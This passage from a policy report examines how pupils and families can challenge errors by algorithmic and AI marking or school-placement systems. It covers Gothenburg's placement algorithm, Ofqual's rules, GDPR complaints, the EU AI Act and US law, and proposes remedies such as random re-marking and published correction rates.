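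The city corrected some of this itself, announcing in *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020) that 70 pupils entering year 4 would get new places for the autumn, with decisions for other years to follow. Many children did not benefit. PulseAugur's *Swedish algorithm wrongly assigned hundreds of students to distant schools*, a summary of a Guardian article, describes children who stayed throughout junior high in schools they had not chosen.

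Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher with a law background whose son was one of the pupils placed by the algorithm, sued the city. She asked the court to assess the code itself rather than to give him a better place. In a chapter of Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), published by the think tank FEPS, she explains that "systematic errors can never be corrected by individual redress". The city replied that the software had only supported its decisions, much as Ofqual had said of its own model. The court left it to Kronblad to show that the system was unlawful, which she could not do without the code.

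Courts normally expect claimants to prove their case, since otherwise anyone could make a city justify every decision. But the rule assumes that both sides can get the evidence, and here only the city could. A court could ask the parent for a few suspicious results, such as three children sent across the river past nearer schools, and then require the city to explain how the system produced them. In Houston, by contrast, the teachers' successful argument was based on their inability to check the scores.

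Another weakness of correcting errors one at a time is that the families who push hardest may get the first corrections. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that an outside review found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on the city's school choice and placement process.

### Data protection authorities

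Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can order an organisation to correct personal data, change how it processes them or stop processing them altogether, and it can impose fines. Complaining to the authority is free, but it cannot award compensation, so a family seeking that has to go to court. The authority is unlikely to mark an essay itself, but it could order an exam board to stop using a faulty program or to give a pupil the human review it owes her.

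In August 2020 the UK's data protection regulator told pupils to raise concerns with their exam boards first and to contact it only if they were not satisfied, GRC World Forums reported. Mishcon de Reya's *Potential data protection challenges to A Level results* criticised the regulator for leaving out other rights, such as the right to object to the processing, and for overlooking Ofqual's responsibility for the data. The law firm was right about Ofqual, because the boards had no power to depart from the model. A pupil who wanted to dispute the use of her school's past results had to complain to Ofqual, which had designed the model.

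Complaints usually take too long to save a child's school place. In October 2025, Austria's data protection authority decided a complaint filed in June 2024 about Microsoft 365 Education, software that many schools use. It found that Microsoft had unlawfully tracked a pupil and owed her fuller information about her data. The case was about tracking, but a complaint about a grade would go through the same procedure. The Dutch fine against Uber came four years after the last of the driver deactivations it punished.

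The GDPR lets people go to court if an authority has not dealt with their complaint or updated them on its progress within three months. Three months is far longer than an August admissions round. Since June 2026, UK organisations have had to run their own data protection complaints procedure, and they have 30 days just to acknowledge a complaint.

A temporary ban on processing is the power best suited to exam season, because an authority can impose it before finishing its investigation. But the authority would have to know about the grading method before the results came out, and Ofqual disclosed its formula only on results day.

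### Ofqual's rule on machine marking

Ofqual forbids English exam boards from using AI as the only marker of a pupil's work, and wrote to all of them in September 2023 to say so. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgment in marking, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marks unfair. The rule rests on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person" who marks or reviews marking, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* points out. An update in July 2026 left the regulatory approach unchanged, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

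The ban protects pupils better than a right to complain, because exam boards have to comply even if nobody notices a bad mark. It covers about 240 organisations, which together issue about 11 million certificates a year. But it would not have prevented the events of 2020. Ofqual distinguishes AI from statistical modelling and from computer marking that follows fixed rules set by people, so a formula that adjusts grades to a school's past results is probably outside the ban.

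The word "sole" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in data protection law. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, describes several ways to involve people if AI became the main marker. A second marker could read some or all of the scripts, or experts could monitor only the overall statistics, in which case no person would read most pupils' work. Williamson calls the amount of human involvement needed for accountability a key regulatory question, which Ofqual has yet to answer.

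The paper also shows why the type of software matters to anyone contesting a mark. Experts can fully trace the scores of older engines that count chosen features, and these engines always give the same essay the same score. Neither is guaranteed with a large language model. Williamson finds no general case yet that AI marking is valid for important exams, and asks for separate evidence for each qualification. She does not consider agreement with human marks sufficient evidence by itself.

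The testing industry is more impatient. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association argues that human markers are also inconsistent, and cites a project in which software agreed with the benchmark marks for more than 91 per cent of answers. The project sensibly sent answers to people when the software's confidence was low. But the figure covers only one project, which the association chose as a good example.

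A pupil who suspects that no person marked her paper could use the rule in an appeal, since appeals can be based on a board's failure to follow procedures. She would first have to find out how the board had marked it.

### Fines, rebukes and contracts

Ofqual can give an exam board binding directions, fine it or withdraw its right to offer qualifications. It told a UK Parliament committee that it took 26 enforcement actions in 2025. In November 2026, Ofqual fined AQA, the largest English board, £350,000 after 56 errors in geography materials for blind and visually impaired pupils, as Kenney (2026) reported in *AQA fined £350k for errors in braille assessment materials*.

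These measures come late for the pupils concerned. In July 2026 Ofqual rebuked Pearson for preventable failures in an A level maths paper that tens of thousands of pupils had taken the previous summer (Booth, 2026, *Pearson rebuked over A-level maths paper failures*). A fine or a rebuke does not change anyone's grade, though it gives boards a reason to be more careful next time. In 2020 Ofqual could not do even this, because it had designed the method that pupils were complaining about.

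A government that buys a test can act within weeks. Pearson's marking and data systems failed in 2026, the first year of its £180 million contract to run England's SATs, the tests pupils take at 11. Schools received the results on 16 July, nine days late. No AI marking was involved, but a motion in the UK Parliament (2026) noted reports that the system had attached a mark to the wrong question. Schools Week's *KS2 SATs results 2026* (2026) reported that schools got until 7 September instead of 24 July to ask for reviews, and that the education department considered financial penalties and cancelling the contract. The later deadline was the most useful step for a child with a wrong mark.

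The department is now considering extra safeguards for the next contract, Kenney (2026) reported in *Ministers to consider extra 'safeguards' for SATs contracts*. For machine marking, a contract could require the company to keep every answer as its software received it, pay for random re-marks, and correct every affected pupil's marks at its own expense. But a buyer has mixed motives for enforcing such terms, because it chose the company, shares the embarrassment of a failure, and has to find someone else to mark the next tests if it cancels the contract.

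### Who will supervise the AI Act in schools

Each EU member state appoints its own market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product rules, to supervise AI. The AI Act assigns most financial uses to financial regulators and several police and migration uses to data protection authorities, but lets each country choose who supervises education. Depending on the country, a family may therefore have to complain to a telecoms regulator or a data protection authority.

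Anyone can complain to these authorities. Once the high-risk rules apply to education in December 2027, an authority will be able to make a company fix or withdraw its marking software, and to fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). Each country decides to what extent public bodies, which include most schools, can be fined. The authority's job is to make the product comply, so a pupil whose complaint succeeds still has to ask her school or exam board to change her mark.

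### American enforcement and the new state laws

Parents in the United States cannot sue a school for breaking the federal law on school records. The Supreme Court settled this in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), leaving enforcement to the US Department of Education, which can withhold funding. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court ruled that individuals can sue under the main federal ban on race discrimination in funded programmes only when the discrimination is intentional. If an automated essay scorer unintentionally marks down students for writing in a dialect, their families must rely on the government to enforce that ban.

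In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that covers decisions about access to education. As passed, it would give a person the reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then moved in 2026 to replace it with a narrower law starting in January 2027. The 2024 law applies to those "doing business" in the state, so it is doubtful that it covers public school districts. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

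From 1 January 2027, for-profit businesses above a certain size must follow the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. The rules cover decisions about admission to academic programmes, diplomas and certificates, and suspension and expulsion. Businesses must notify people beforehand, give them access to information about the decision and, in many cases, let them opt out. The rules do not apply to public schools or non-profit colleges. A covered college does not have to offer an opt-out from software that it uses only to assess applicants' ability to do the course, provided the software works as intended and does not discriminate.

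Most American children attend public schools, so neither state's law is likely to help a pupil with a wrong test score. She still depends on whatever rescoring her state's testing programme offers.

### Which routes can save a place

| Route | What it can order | A real timetable | Can it arrive before a place is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English court | A new decision in place of an unlawful one | GCSE English: results August 2012, judgment February 2013 | Rarely, though the threat of a case may work |
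| US federal court | An end to the unfair use of a score | Houston: claim 2014, settlement October 2017 | Very unlikely |
| Data protection authority | Correction, a halt to processing, fines | Microsoft in Austria: complaint June 2024, decision October 2025 | Only with an urgent temporary order |
| Ofqual | Directions to a board, fines | A level maths: exam summer 2025, rebuke July 2026 | Very unlikely after results day |
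| Buyer of the test | Contract penalties, longer deadlines for reviews | SATs: results 16 July 2026, review deadline moved to 7 September | Possibly |
| Body that made the error | A new mark or place | Gothenburg: new places in May 2020 for the autumn | Yes, if it acts on its own findings |

The body that made the error can correct it fastest because it already has the data and needs nobody's permission. Outside enforcers are most useful when they make such bodies look for errors before anyone complains.

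### Testing and random re-marks

Testing before use catches faults that would otherwise affect the first pupils. Gothenburg could have compared a few dozen trial placements with real travel routes, which would probably have revealed the problem in an afternoon. Ofqual tested its model, but with rankings from real exam marks, which it would not have in 2020. A useful test uses data of the same quality as the real system will use.

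The main cost comes from testers repeating the work for each qualification, and again whenever a company changes the underlying model. A GCSE with hundreds of thousands of entries can easily absorb this cost, but a vocational certificate with 200 candidates can't, so its exam board would do better to keep human markers.

When people re-mark a random sample of answers, they find faults that appear later or that families have no reason to suspect. In Texas, people re-score about a quarter of the answers marked by software, including some picked at random, but a much smaller random sample can reveal a rare fault. If software badly mismarks one essay in 500, a random sample of 1,000 essays has about an 86 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes an essay, re-marking the sample takes 83 hours, or a little over two weeks' work for one marker. Somebody then has to investigate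 each large gap between the two marks.

### Records and published rates

A pupil cannot prove that the software received only 64 of her 210 words if the exam board has deleted the text the software received. The board should keep that text, the version of the software, the score and any change a person made. Storage costs little, since a million essays of that length would fit on an ordinary memory stick. But keeping essays puts pupils' privacy at risk because hackers could steal them, so the board should delete the records once the last possible challenge is over.

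The project that the e-Assessment Association describes kept a full audit trail of its marking decisions. The AI Act will require schools and exam boards that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months from results day in August ends in February, which is long enough for even the slowest appeal to an English exam board but not for a complaint like the Austrian one, which took 16 months.

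Publishing how often challenges change results helps families judge whether a challenge is worth the fee, and lets outsiders see which exam papers produce the most corrections. Ofqual publishes these rates every year and exam boards already have the figures, so the extra cost is small. A board that uses software to mark exams should publish separate rates for machine and human marks.

Publication could also lead a board that wants to look accurate to become stricter about changing marks, which would lower its rate without reducing its errors. The board should therefore publish the results of its random re-marks alongside the rate, because it cannot improve those results by turning down requests.

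### Correcting everyone affected by one fault

Once one family has found a fault, other families affected by it should not have to find it themselves. If an appeal reveals a failure in an exam board's assessment process, Ofqual's General Conditions require the board to take all reasonable steps to identify other affected pupils and to correct or reduce the effect.

A similar search helped American college applicants, but barely in time. After two students asked for a hand check of their October 2005 SAT admissions tests, the test's owner and scoring contractor found that 4,411 students had scores that were too low. Colleges learned of the errors in March 2006, when many were already choosing whom to admit. The owner did not lower about 600 scores that were too high. This spared students who had done nothing wrong, but may have left some with an advantage over applicants for the same places.

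Correcting a score is most expensive when everyone's results depend on everyone else's. Houston's school district told teachers that it would not recalculate one teacher's score, because it would have to rerun the whole analysis at great expense and might change other teachers' scores. A designer can avoid much of this problem by marking each pupil's work independently of other pupils' work, and by setting aside money and time for one full rerun before the results become final.

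### Complaints by groups

Some errors show up only in combined results, and some families will never complain on their own. A group can share the cost and combine its evidence. In Minnesota in 2000, a father insisted on seeing his daughter's maths test and found that the testing company had used a wrong answer key. The company had wrongly failed almost 8,000 pupils, and some had missed their graduation. Few of the pupils could have afforded to sue alone, but they brought a joint lawsuit and settled for $7 million in 2002.

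Under the GDPR, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked. The UK has not adopted the second option. A children's charity there that spots a biased marking engine must therefore find a pupil willing to be named in the complaint, even though her classmates might find out.

A regulator could reduce the risk of campaign groups flooding it with political complaints by accepting group complaints only from established non-profit bodies that present some evidence of a pattern. Those bodies need data to do so, but in 2020 Ofqual took a year to release the school-by-school figures that would have shown which pupils lost most. Publishing such figures on results day, leaving out very small classes to protect pupils' privacy, would cost little and give groups data to use while universities still had places.
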